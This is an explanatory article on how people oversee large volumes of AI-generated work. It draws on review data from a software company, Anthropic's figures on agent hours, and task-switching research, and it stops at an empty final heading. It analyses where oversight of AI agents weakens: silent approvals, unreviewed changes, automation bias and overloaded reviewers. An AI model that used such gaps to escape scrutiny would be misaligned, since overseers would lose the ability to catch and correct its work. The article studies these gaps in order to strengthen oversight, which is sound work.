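# Human oversight of large volumes of AI-generated work and the limits of context switching

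## What does overseeing AI-generated work involve?

Human oversight of AI-generated work means having a person supervise what AI systems produce, such as computer code, documents and decisions about people, with the authority to correct or stop it. This is difficult in practice because these systems write faster than people read. In *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), Brysbaert estimated from 190 studies with 18,573 participants that adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute. At that rate, reading 100,000 words of AI output once takes about seven hours, not counting time to check figures or decide what to do about doubtful paragraphs. People read fiction faster, at 260 words a minute, which Brysbaert attributed to the longer words in non-fiction, so a dense contract would probably take longer than seven hours for the same number of words.

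Much of this output comes from agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of several steps with little or no human input. An agent asked why customers are cancelling their subscriptions might search the sales records, read the complaints, run some statistics and write a report. There is no agreed definition of an agent. The AI developer Anthropic, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), counts any AI system as an agent if it has tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, uses goals to distinguish agents from ordinary software. An engineer can inspect a conventional program's instructions before anyone runs them, but an agent receives a goal and works out what to do as it goes, so there is no finished plan to inspect in advance. Much of the checking therefore has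 to happen while the agent works or after it has finished.

### Directing and reviewing

Supervising AI agents involves directing them and reviewing their work. Directing means setting the task, answering the agent's questions and choosing between the options it offers. Reviewing means checking the work, before or after it takes effect. The same person often does both, but the jobs require different knowledge. A person directing an agent has to know what they want, but may lack the expertise a reviewer needs to tell whether the result is right.

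Agents most often interrupt people to ask for direction. Anthropic examined 500,000 completed stretches of work by Claude Code, its programming agent, and grouped the common reasons it stopped. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer a choice between approaches, in 13% to clarify a vague request, in 12% to ask for missing credentials or access, and in 11% to request approval before an action. The shares are rough because Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to sort the reasons.

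Good direction can make review easier, as the programmer Simon Willison describes in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle* (2025). When code arrives unannounced, the reviewer has to work out what it is for, whether the project needs it and whether the approach is sensible before looking at the details. A reviewer who has already settled those questions in a written specification only has to confirm that the code matches it. However, someone who checks work against their own specification can easily miss a mistake in the specification itself.

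### Approving, monitoring and sampling

Organisations usually arrange oversight in one of three ways: a person approves each step or item, watches the work and intervenes, or checks a sample afterwards.

When an AI agent drafts replies to tenants and the landlord reads each one before sending it, the landlord is approving each item. Claude Code's default settings also require the user to approve every action by hand. Approving each item takes more work as the number of steps grows. Among customers who build on its models, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of agents' individual actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approval becomes impractical as steps multiply, but also that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom anyway. Its data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

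An overseer can also monitor an agent and intervene when needed, as when a hotel manager lets an agent answer booking enquiries, watches the conversations and takes over if a guest becomes angry. Users of Claude Code move towards this arrangement as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure exceeded 40%. Over a similar progression, the share of turns (a turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops) in which users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets both trends as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving every action but stay ready to step in. That is plausible, but Anthropic sells the product, and even experienced users left about nine turns in ten alone. A count of interruptions cannot show how closely users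 were watching or whether they interrupted when something had gone wrong.

The third arrangement suits a finance officer whose agent processes 5,000 expense claims in a week. On Friday the officer checks fifty at random. If 2% of the claims contain an error, there are 100 errors in total, and the sample will contain one on average. The officer gets a rough idea of how often the agent goes wrong, but about 99 mistaken claims go through. Sampling therefore helps the officer learn about the agent more than it corrects the agent's work, and it is safest where somebody can still reverse a mistake later. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that would still be 8,000 in a million actions.

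### What makes review meaningful

A person can hold any of these positions and have no real chance of catching a mistake. Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the time, information and skill to find a serious error and the power to stop or change the work.

The fullest account of what oversight requires comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024). In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, a person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it (causal power), they know about the risk and the action (epistemic access), they are able to carry the action out (self-control), and they want to (fitting intentions). The first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, and adding the fourth makes their oversight effective, or "meaningful", which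 Sterz and colleagues use as a synonym. They treat competence as something that helps a person meet these conditions rather than as a fifth one, and time pressure as a circumstance that can undermine them.

A large volume of work puts each condition at risk, most obviously epistemic access. This means knowing enough about the situation to make a decision: what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would achieve. A reviewer with 200 items to clear in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, enough to read about 570 words with no time left to look anything up. Reliable systems also make oversight harder, though less visibly. Sterz and colleagues point out that when a machine has been right for a long time, it is rational to turn to other tasks. A person with a long queue always has other tasks. The result is automation bias, the tendency to accept a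 machine's output without enough independent checking.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference, and what it requires depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the admissions officer can disregard the ranking. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A large volume of work can turn a real option into something close to a pseudo-option by delaying review. If an agent's work takes effect on Monday and the reviewer reaches it on Thursday, the reviewer can still reject it, but it has already had consequences for three days, and other work may depend on it.

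Losing the power to act may also weaken a person's grasp of the situation. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This finding is about how people perceived their own role, so it doesn't show whether they would have overlooked more errors.

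Self-control, in this framework, is the capacity to decide on a course of action and follow through with it, which includes staying attentive to the task. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles. If the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering, the oversight fails, even with good controls and information. Exhaustion has a similar effect. Reviewing agents' work in bulk can be both uneventful and exhausting, since the reviewer spends all day checking items that are nearly all fine.

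The remaining condition, fitting intentions, fails when the reviewer has reasons to want something other than a correct result. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must guard against unfair rankings and also invite only the strongest candidates. Volume targets can create the same conflict. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed changes per engineer. Under such a goal, reviewing a colleague's work takes time that engineers could use to raise their own count. A reviewer who must file a report after every override may also let a bad output stand if they doubt they could justify overriding it.

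This argument is conceptual, and its links between working conditions and failures of oversight are mostly reasoned from earlier psychology. It is also deliberately vague. How much knowledge or power is "sufficient" depends on what is at stake, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much effectiveness is enough in a given setting. The framework can therefore help identify where a particular review is likely to fail, but not how many items a person can safely review per day. So far, it has mainly been used in design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the overseer's job and argues, for instance, that a stimulating task and some autonomy help people stay attentive. Lawmakers have also taken up the idea of effective oversight, notably in the European Union's AI Act.

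### Pull requests, and why the data come from software

Most of the evidence on how people review agents' work comes from programming, so this section uses some programming terms. A program's code sits in a repository, a shared store that keeps every earlier version. Programmers on a team normally change the main version by submitting a pull request, a proposed change that shows which lines would be removed and which would replace them. Colleagues can comment, ask for corrections or approve it, and then someone merges it into the main version. A pull request is much like an office contract with tracked changes that a partner has to accept. Agents can write pull requests too.

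Review coverage is the share of items that any person looks at. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which studies public repositories, counts a pull request as reviewed if at least one human other than its author has submitted a formal review. In that paper, He and colleagues distinguish substantive reviews, which include at least one written comment, from silent approvals, where the reviewer accepts the change without commenting. If people review 60 of 100 pull requests and comment on 25, coverage is 60% and the substantive share is 25%.

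Neither number measures meaningful review, because a reviewer may read the code carefully for an hour and approve it without comment, or comment only on a misspelt name. Software bots produced about 38% of the review records, so He and colleagues had to separate these out. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises work by Duma and colleagues reporting that people involved in AI-written pull requests often steer the agent rather than independently examine the code. Some of what the records list as reviewing is therefore directing, in the terms used above.

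Even so, hardly any other occupation leaves records as detailed as programming does. Each pull request records its author, its size, the time of every review and the text of every comment, and many on the hosting service GitHub are public. Such records let He and colleagues follow 196,212 pull requests at a single company over 28 months. A manager who skims an AI-drafted memo and forwards it leaves no comparable trace. Programmers also adopted agents earlier than most other workers. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's data from early 2026, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. That share somewhat overstates the lead, because programming tasks involve many small actions, each counted separately.

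The definitions of directing, reviewing and meaningful review apply to any kind of work, but the numbers are harder to apply outside software. Programmers can run automated tests on a change and can usually restore the previous version if it fails. People who review medical letters or benefit decisions often have neither safeguard, so a level of coverage that is tolerable in software could be dangerous in those fields.

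### From control rooms to parallel agents

The idea of a person overseeing machines that do the work is half a century old. In *Toward a General Model of Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1976) described a person who divides attention among several displays and occasionally gives new instructions to a computer, which controls a physical process directly and continuously. His examples included aircraft, nuclear power stations and large chemical plants. In a later note, *Automation*, Sheridan divided supervision into planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Planning and programming correspond to directing, while monitoring and diagnosing correspond to reviewing. Intervening can belong to either, since it may correct a fault or change the goal.

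The comparison with agents is limited because a power station's instruments reduce the state of the plant to a few dials and alarms, while an agent's output is often a long text or a body of code, and no instrument shows whether it is right. Foster nonetheless sees the human role in computing moving from issuing commands to supervising, as Sheridan described. He argues that detailed supervision may be feasible with one agent, but with hundreds the problem becomes deciding which of them deserve scrutiny and when an agent should pause and ask.

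This became an everyday question for programmers in 2025. *New trend*, an article in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, reported that more software engineers were starting several agents at once on separate tasks. Osmani's *The Code Agent Orchestra* compares the change to moving from programming with one partner to managing a team, where the supervisor plans the work, hands it out and checks in periodically. Willison had been sceptical of running agents in parallel because he could barely keep up with one model's output and expected his reviewing speed to be the bottleneck. By October 2025 he was running several at once, though he could still review and finish only one significant change at a time. He gave the other agents work that needed little checking, such as throwaway experiments, explanations of existing code, minor repairs and changes he had specified in detail.

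## How much AI-generated work do people actually read?

At one software company that adopted AI heavily, the share of pull requests that any colleague reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The figures come from He and colleagues, who followed the company from January 2024, when AI wrote almost none of its pull requests, to April 2026, when it wrote around 90% of them. Employees reviewed more pull requests in total than before, but the number of pull requests grew faster.

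### A company that set out to double its output

The company sells customer-support software to other businesses and employs several hundred engineers. It pays for AI coding tools without capping their use. Its chief technology officer announced the doubling target in June 2025 and gave the engineers twelve months to reach it. The company gave the researchers its records on 802 developers but took no part in the analysis.

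The researchers compared each developer with their own earlier record, then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. Comparing users with non-users would have overstated AI's effect, because developers who took up AI early had already been submitting far more pull requests than their colleagues. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while colleagues who have not started go from 20 to 24. The researchers would expect the developer to have reached 24 without AI, so they would attribute only the increase from 24 to 30, a gain of 25%, to AI.

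This difference-in-differences design assumes that, without AI, the developer would have followed the same path as the others. Output was flat in the months before developers adopted AI, which supports the assumption, but some of them may also have started working longer hours in the month they adopted it. In a separate analysis of working days, extra days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. It is unclear how much of that increase AI caused. The main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither of which was statistically significant. Whatever the cause, reviewers had more pull requests to review.

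### Where the extra work went

Total volume rose by a factor of 3.1, because the company also had more developers submitting code. The number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled. Measured in lines of code, the load probably more than doubled, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

The table below converts the percentages into counts to show how the amount of reviewing changed. It starts from 100 pull requests before the surge, multiplies that number by 3.1, and applies each period's review shares. The counts are approximate because the published shares are rounded and may not start from exactly the same months as the volume figure.

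| | Before the surge | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a colleague | 89 | 211 |
| of which with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| of which approved silently | 50 | 146 |
| No colleague reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

By this calculation, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before and commented on about two-thirds more. The number that no colleague looked at grew ninefold. Most of the added human reviews were silent approvals. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval can follow an hour of careful reading, but reviewers with twice the load probably gave each change less attention.

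AI review filled much of the gap. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking the share reviewed by humans within months of the announcement. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically after AI review, without requiring a human reviewer.

He et al. counted only reviewers other than the person who submitted the change, so someone may still have read a change that no colleague reviewed. A developer who directs an agent may read every line of its code before submitting it, or none of it, and the records look the same in both cases. If AI wrote 90% of pull requests and 32% had no human reviewer, then at least 22% of all pull requests were AI-written changes that only the submitter could have read.

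Reviewers do not seem to have neglected AI-written changes more than other changes. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, and allowing for size, those that the company had labelled as AI-written were just as likely to receive a human review. They took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging and received about 9% more human comments, but did not go through more rounds of revision. The researchers interpret this as closer engagement by reviewers. That may be right, but the 20% is elapsed time, which includes meetings, breaks and work on other pull requests.

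The delays were also uneven. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a substantive review took more than about 63 hours to go from first commit (the first saved piece of code) to merging. That threshold peaked at 114 hours in 2025 and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Delays across all pull requests eased in early 2026, mainly because fewer of them received a substantive review.

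### Did the missing review matter?

If review had been catching serious errors, its decline would probably have let more through. Programmers sometimes undo a bad change by submitting a pull request called a revert. At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and it did not rise when individual developers adopted AI.

One explanation is that the lost reviews had caught little. Many may have been formalities, or the AI reviewers may have found the same errors. Developers may also have chosen sensibly which changes to let through. A second test offers some support. If AI-written code were reaching the product with more defects, its authors should soon have had to fix it. Within seven days, authors followed an AI-labelled pull request with a bug fix 5.3 percentage points more often than they did after other pull requests, but they also followed it with a new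 feature 4.8 points more often. People who use AI heavily submit more of everything, and the remaining difference in bug fixes was too small to distinguish from chance.

The opposing explanation is that reverts miss most of the harm. A change is reverted only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change rather than patch it. An unexploited security hole doesn't lead to a revert, and neither does clumsy code that only makes the next change harder. When fewer people read the code, fewer people can notice its faults. The share of changes reverted can also mislead, because reverts per developer rose 1.4 times at April 2026 levels of AI use while pull requests rose 1.8 times. Developers were undoing more changes even as the proportion fell.

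The most worrying figure for the company is the number of bug fixes per developer, which rose 2.6 times. He and colleagues had no access to the company's list of known faults, so they could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old defects or new ones that AI had introduced. Their follow-up test does not resolve this, because it covers only repairs by the same author in the same repository within two weeks. It would miss a fault that a different engineer fixed three months later.

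The researchers claim only that the evidence counts against a sudden drop in quality, which seems the right reading. The revert figures cannot settle the dispute because they do not compare reviewed changes with unreviewed ones. A company could make that comparison itself by having experienced engineers check a random sample of the changes it merged without review and count the serious errors. Review also teaches colleagues how the code works, and even a good result would not account for that benefit.

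He and colleagues also caution that they studied a single company, that its developers chose when to adopt AI, and that it may have attached the AI label more readily to safer changes. The company's generous budgets and many new repositories make its productivity gain closer to an upper bound than an average. The decline in review, however, could be steeper at a company under more pressure or shallower at one that accepts delays. That decline was also measured over time without a comparison group, so other changes at the company may have contributed to it.

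### Public code and the AI laboratories

Public repositories show a similar trend, though by a cruder measure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. The projects produced more code, and people wrote fewer review comments per line. The rate was far lower for what the paper calls automated fleet accounts, which submit agents' work in bulk.

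Comments per line can fall even when people are reviewing more. If a project goes from 1,000 new lines and ten comments to 3,000 new lines and twenty comments, reviewers have written twice as many comments, but the rate has dropped by a third. AI may well write wordier code, which would also lower the rate. At the company He and colleagues studied, lines per pull request grew while the number of files did not. Pooling all the code also gives the most weight to whoever submits the most, so a few prolific automated accounts could lower the rate even if ordinary contributors received as much attention as before. The trend is therefore good evidence that each line gets less discussion, but weaker evidence that the typical contributor does. The paper also uses the trend to argue for a new kind of audit, in which developers have to explain their work to an independent examiner.

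It is harder to observe how much people read inside the companies that build the most advanced models, but some of their staff have described their habits. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. It quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that he barely looks at raw code any more. Another, who posts under the name roon, said that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of a model to read what another has produced, and that people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. Researchers who post about their habits may not be typical, but these individual remarks suggest that some skilled people have deliberately stopped reading the code because they no longer consider it practical.

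### The attention shortage at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) concludes that human attention has become the bottleneck for what the company's agents can produce. The study drew on employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys and interviews with 17 employees, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. One engineer described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*). One reason for caution about the study's figures is that two of the four researchers are economists at Anthropic, which sells the agents and benefits from a finding that people are what holds them back.

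The most quoted figure compares working hours. By August 2026, interactive agents (those an employee directs) were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the company's research organisations the ratio was 19 to one, Financial Express reports. Agents can run in parallel, so a person who keeps six going through an eight-hour day adds 48 agent hours to the total. Agent hours don't measure how much text or code the agents produce, so the ratio is a poor guide to how much there is to read, though it is a reasonable guide to how many agents each person has to attend to.

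The August ratio of agents' hours to people's isn't directly comparable with the one from March 2026, when agents' hours first exceeded people's. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the March comparison included both interactive agents and autonomous agents, which run without an employee directing them. The August figure excludes autonomous agents, so describing the change as a rise from one-to-one to six-to-one probably understates the growth.

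The second finding is that agents spend about 80% of interactive session time waiting for a person, according to both Business Today and TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead reports that waiting for people accounts for 80% of session delays, which could be much less time. If delays made up a quarter of a session, waiting for people would take up only a fifth of it. The first version is more likely to be correct, since Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also takes the study to mean that agents spend more time waiting for people than working.

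Waiting time is a weak measure of how overloaded people are. An agent that finishes at 5:30 p.m. and gets its answer at 9 the next morning has waited fifteen and a half hours, but its supervisor was asleep for half that time. Unless the count excludes nights, weekends and abandoned sessions, they will make up much of the total. The waiting may also matter little. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little compared with an idle engineer, and a supervisor who lets five agents wait while concentrating on a sixth may be doing the job well.

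How the two findings combine depends on whether an agent's working hours include the time it spends waiting. If they do, six agent hours contain only about 1.2 hours of actual work, and people have a handful of mostly idle agents. If they don't, each hour of human work corresponds to about thirty hours of open sessions, which is more conversations than a person could follow.

The third finding, from Wilmers and colleagues, is an estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Hochstein explains that the estimate converts the average number of tokens (words or parts of words) that agents produce per session into reading time. Nobody observed employees reading for that long. At Brysbaert's rate of 238 words a minute, a person could read about 286,000 words, or roughly three novels, in half of a 40-hour week.

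Much of that text may never have needed to be read. Agents write commands, notes to themselves and drafts that they later replace, and a count of all their tokens would include these. A few very long sessions can also raise an average sharply. A sales representative who wants a summary of a customer's history needs to read only the summary and perhaps a few of the passages it is based on. Half a week is therefore probably too high an estimate of how much reading is necessary.

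In another respect it is too low, because reading something once is not the same as checking it. Non-technical staff also use agents to write software, and Financial Express reports that their coding sessions rose from two a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026. A recruiter could read every line of a program in the allotted time but lack the skill to tell whether it was right.

### Beyond software

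Between December 2025 and May 2026, contracts processed per legal employee at Anthropic rose by a factor of 3.1 and invoices per accounts payable employee by a factor of 1.4, according to company records reported by Financial Express. A lawyer who used to spend an hour on each contract, and who works the same hours as before, now has about 19 minutes. If the agent fills in standard terms and highlights the unusual clauses, that may be enough time to read the important parts as closely as before. The output figures don't measure how closely lawyers read, and they don't come with comment and approval records like those that exist for code.

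Surveys cover more occupations but rely on self-reports. The Work AI Institute surveyed 6,000 digital workers about the hours that AI saves them and the hours they spend checking and fixing its output, and 41% said they had delivered work they could not explain. Its sponsor, Glean, sells AI software to employers and so has an interest in the results. People are also poor at estimating how they spend their time, so the balance between hours saved and hours spent checking deserves little weight. The 41% figure is more persuasive because delivering work they cannot explain is embarrassing, and workers have more reason to hide it than to invent it. The figure does not measure how often they did so or whether the work was wrong.

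None of these studies covers hospitals, courts, schools or welfare offices, and their figures would be a poor basis for guessing what happens there. Review coverage fell at the software company partly because its rules let changes through without human review. If a doctor has to sign every letter an AI system drafts, coverage will stay at 100% however many letters arrive. But signing an unchanged draft is like a silent approval, so a hospital that wanted to know whether its doctors were reading the letters would have to record how long each one stayed open and how often the doctor changed it.

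## What does it cost a person to switch between tasks?

In the best-known laboratory experiments, switching between two simple tasks slows a person by 0.05 to 1.5 seconds. Switching between substantial pieces of work can take minutes, because the person also has to remember where they were. People supervising several AI agents make this longer kind of switch whenever they turn from one agent to another. Nobody appears to have timed these switches directly, so estimates come from psychology experiments and from studies of office workers and programmers.

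### Switching in the laboratory

The switch cost is the time and accuracy a person loses by changing tasks. Psychologists measure it by comparing how people perform when they alternate between two tasks with how they perform when they repeat one. In *Executive Control of Cognitive Processes in Task Switching*, Rubinstein, Meyer and Evans (2001) asked 12 students to sort decks of 24 cards, either by one rule throughout or by two rules in turn. In the harder version, each rule combined two features, such as the shape and number of the objects on the card. Students took about 42 seconds to sort a deck by one rule and about 74 seconds when they alternated, so each of the 23 switches added about 1.4 seconds. Errors rose from under 3% to 7.5%. When each rule concerned only one feature, a switch added less than 0.6 seconds.

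In a second experiment, 36 students solved arithmetic problems. Half of them saw a plus, minus, multiplication or division sign on each card, and the rest had to remember which operation came next. The costs per switch, in milliseconds, were:

| | Sign on the card | No sign |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 63 | 508 |
| Multiplication and division | 776 | 1,265 |

Rubinstein and colleagues explain these results by dividing a switch into two steps. The person changes their goal ("now subtract"), then activates the rules for pursuing it. A sign on the card speeds up the change of goal, and simpler rules take less time to activate. The effect of the signs is weaker evidence, because it comes from comparing two groups of 18 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A rival explanation is that the rules of the previous task stay active and interfere with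 the new one. In the review *Task switching*, Monsell (2003) concluded that this interference and the work of changing goals and rules probably both contribute.

Preparation reduces the switch cost but does not remove it. In *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, Rogers and Monsell (1995) showed people pairs of characters and had them classify either the digit as odd or even or the letter as a consonant or vowel. The task changed on every second trial, so participants always knew which task was next. The switch cost fell as the pause before the next pair grew to 600 milliseconds, but it was still large at 1,200. Rogers and Monsell concluded that people cannot finish switching until they see the new material.

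That remaining cost affected only the first item after a switch, which is a reason to work through similar items one after another. However, people are slower even at repeating a task when they know they may soon have to switch to another. LaPlume et al. (2022) call this the mixing cost and note that it tends to be larger than the switch cost. If this effect carries over to office work, having several jobs open would slow a person down even while they stick to one.

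The time lost in these experiments is too small to matter much to a supervisor. A hundred switches a day at 1.4 seconds each add up to less than two and a half minutes. But the experiments show that people lose time when they switch tasks even if they have almost nothing to remember, and that they lose more when the rules are more complex.

### Making two decisions at once

People can't easily avoid the effects of switching by doing two tasks at once. The psychologist Harold Pashler studied this with experiments in which a second signal arrives before the person has responded to the first. Someone might have to name the pitch of a tone, then see a letter and press the matching key. The second response takes longer when the signals are closer together.

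Pashler's explanation is a response-selection bottleneck, meaning that people can perceive one signal while dealing with another but can choose only one response at a time. Suppose that in each task a person needs 100 milliseconds to perceive the signal, 150 to choose a response and 100 to make the movement. If the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, the person has perceived it 150 milliseconds after the tone but is still choosing a response to the tone until 250. The choice about the letter waits 100 milliseconds, so the response to the letter takes 450 milliseconds instead of 350.

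Not everyone accepts the bottleneck. In a model by Meyer and Kieras, which Rubinstein and colleagues describe, people can choose both responses at once but hold back the second because their instructions give priority to the first, so the delay is partly a strategy.

The software entrepreneur Julien Danjou runs between five and twenty agents at once. In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, he cites the bottleneck to explain why he cannot keep up with them, but admits that he is stretching the idea, and the stretch is considerable. A lawyer cannot review two contracts at once because people read one text at a time, not because of a delay of a tenth of a second.

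### Picking up suspended work

Longer tasks demand much more of memory. Altmann and Trafton, in *Memory for Goals* (2002), treat a suspended goal as a memory that fades while the person does something else. To resume the task, the person has to retrieve that goal despite competition from more recent ones. This is easier if they rehearsed the goal before switching or find a cue that reminds them of it.

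Office workers describe much the same experience. For *No Task Left Behind?* (2005), Mark, Gonzalez and Harris observed 24 employees of a company that provided computing and accounting services to financial firms. One said, "I forget what I was testing and I might retest the same thing." The researchers noted that a cursor blinking after the last typed word can immediately show someone where they left off, but that after opening other windows the person may not remember which document they were working on.

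People can also struggle to let go of the task they have left. Leroy named this attention residue in *Why is it so hard to do my work?* (2009), which reports two experiments on task switching. People who had to leave a task unfinished found it hard to stop thinking about it and did worse on the next one. Finishing the first task did not always prevent this. People moved on most completely when they had finished under time pressure, perhaps because a deadline gave them a stronger sense of being done.

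Parnin and Rugaber's *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* (2011) analysed 10,000 recorded sessions by 86 programmers, who typically took 10 to 15 minutes to start editing code after returning to their work. Much of that time may have been useful, since programmers often need to read code before changing it, even when starting a fresh task. The delay is therefore an upper limit on the time lost to the break itself. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites Meyer and colleagues, who put recovery from an interruption at 10 to 15 minutes for fixing bugs and 30 to 60 minutes for work on architecture and security.

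### Where the "23 minutes" comes from

According to a popular claim, people need 23 minutes to refocus after an interruption. Danjou similarly writes that a person takes more than twenty minutes to return fully to a task. The 23-minute figure comes from Gloria Mark of the University of California, Irvine, whose team followed office workers and timed what they did. In a 2006 interview with Gallup, she said that people resumed 81.9% of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. The 2005 study by Mark and colleagues puts these figures at 77.2% and 25 minutes and 26 seconds.

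Both averages measure how long people were away from the task, including the interruption and any other work they did before returning. Workers in the 2005 study took up an average of 2.26 other pieces of work before returning, and they generally spent about 11 minutes on a piece before leaving it. Multiplying those figures gives about 25 minutes, so other work can account for nearly all the time away. Any time people needed to refocus came after they returned, and the researchers did not measure it.

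The average is also a poor guide to a typical interruption. The standard deviation was almost 55 minutes, more than twice the mean, which suggests that a few absences were very long. For example, if someone returns to nine tasks after five minutes each and to a tenth after three and a half hours, the average is 25.5 minutes.

The claim that it takes 23 minutes to regain concentration probably spread because "returning to work" is ambiguous. UC Irvine's *Neuroscientists say multitasking literally drains the energy reserves of your brain* (2016) gives 23 minutes as the time people take to return to their work, which a reader could easily take to mean regaining concentration. NZ Skeptics' *23 Minutes to regain focus* (2023) wrongly attributes the number to a later laboratory experiment, and objects that the participants worked faster when interrupted.

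*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) describes an experiment in which 48 participants, mostly German university students, played a personnel manager answering 12 emails with the help of a fact sheet. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" telephoned or messaged them with a question about every two minutes. Not counting the time spent on the questions, participants took 22.8 minutes without interruptions and between 20.3 and 20.6 minutes with them. They also wrote slightly shorter emails when interrupted. Their average stress rating rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and they reported more frustration, effort and time pressure.

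Mark and colleagues suggest that people sped up to make up for the time they expected to lose. That is plausible for easy emails, but it does not show that interruptions are harmless to review. Participants made no more errors when interrupted, but the study counted errors such as typing mistakes and misspelt names. A reviewer who hurries through a contract may overlook a missing liability clause without making any errors of that kind. The result may not generalize either, since *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010) reports that interruptions slowed people down and did not affect their stress.

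### Switching between agents

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, is the closest study to an agent supervisor's situation. The researchers interviewed 14 people within their organisation who often ran several coding agents at once, most commonly three. All 14 described extra work in coordinating and monitoring the agents. One participant would concentrate on one agent's window and then be unable to remember, or even find, what they had told another agent. Altmann and Trafton's account would predict this for a goal that has faded and left no cue.

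The researchers then built a tool that plans which tasks can run in parallel, keeps a log of each agent's work and shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers tried short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and reported that switching was less of a burden, even though they supervised an average of one more agent at the busiest point. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. Because the tool combined several kinds of help, the trial can't show how much of the gain came from easier switching.

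Developers' own reports of how often they switch may also be unreliable. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compared survey answers with logs of developers' activity. More than half of the respondents said AI tools had not changed how often they switched context. In the logs, AI users' switches rose by about 6.4 a month, while non-users' fell by about 7.6. The study covers AI tools in general, so it does not show how often people move between agents or how much each move disrupts their work.

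No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how long a supervisor takes to recover after switching from one agent to another, or how many more errors they miss. The findings on memory probably apply best, since supervisors constantly leave unfinished work and come back to it. Leroy's experiments may also be relevant, because an agent that is still running is unfinished work. But a supervisor who has given an agent clear instructions may feel that their own part is done for now, and nobody seems to have tested whether that is enough to stop them thinking about the agent's task.

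Agents also differ from colleagues who telephone or come to the desk, because an agent with a question will usually wait. The supervisor can therefore often choose when to switch. The people Long and colleagues interviewed generally started extra agents to fill the time while another was working. The evidence suggests that switches people choose themselves are, if anything, more disruptive than interruptions from outside. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* cites a study of 17 developers and 4,910 tasks in which self-interruptions could be the more disruptive kind. In the 2005 field study by Mark and colleagues, workers returned to a task after 29 minutes on average when they had interrupted themselves and after about 23 when something else had interrupted them. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, and some people may have chosen to leave a task because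 they were stuck.

Agents' questions are often related to what the supervisor is already doing, which might also make switching easier. Workers in the field study found interruptions on the same subject helpful, and one manager called them "interactions". In the 2008 experiment, however, questions on the same subject saved no time compared with unrelated ones. Related interruptions may still provide useful information.

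### Lowering the cost

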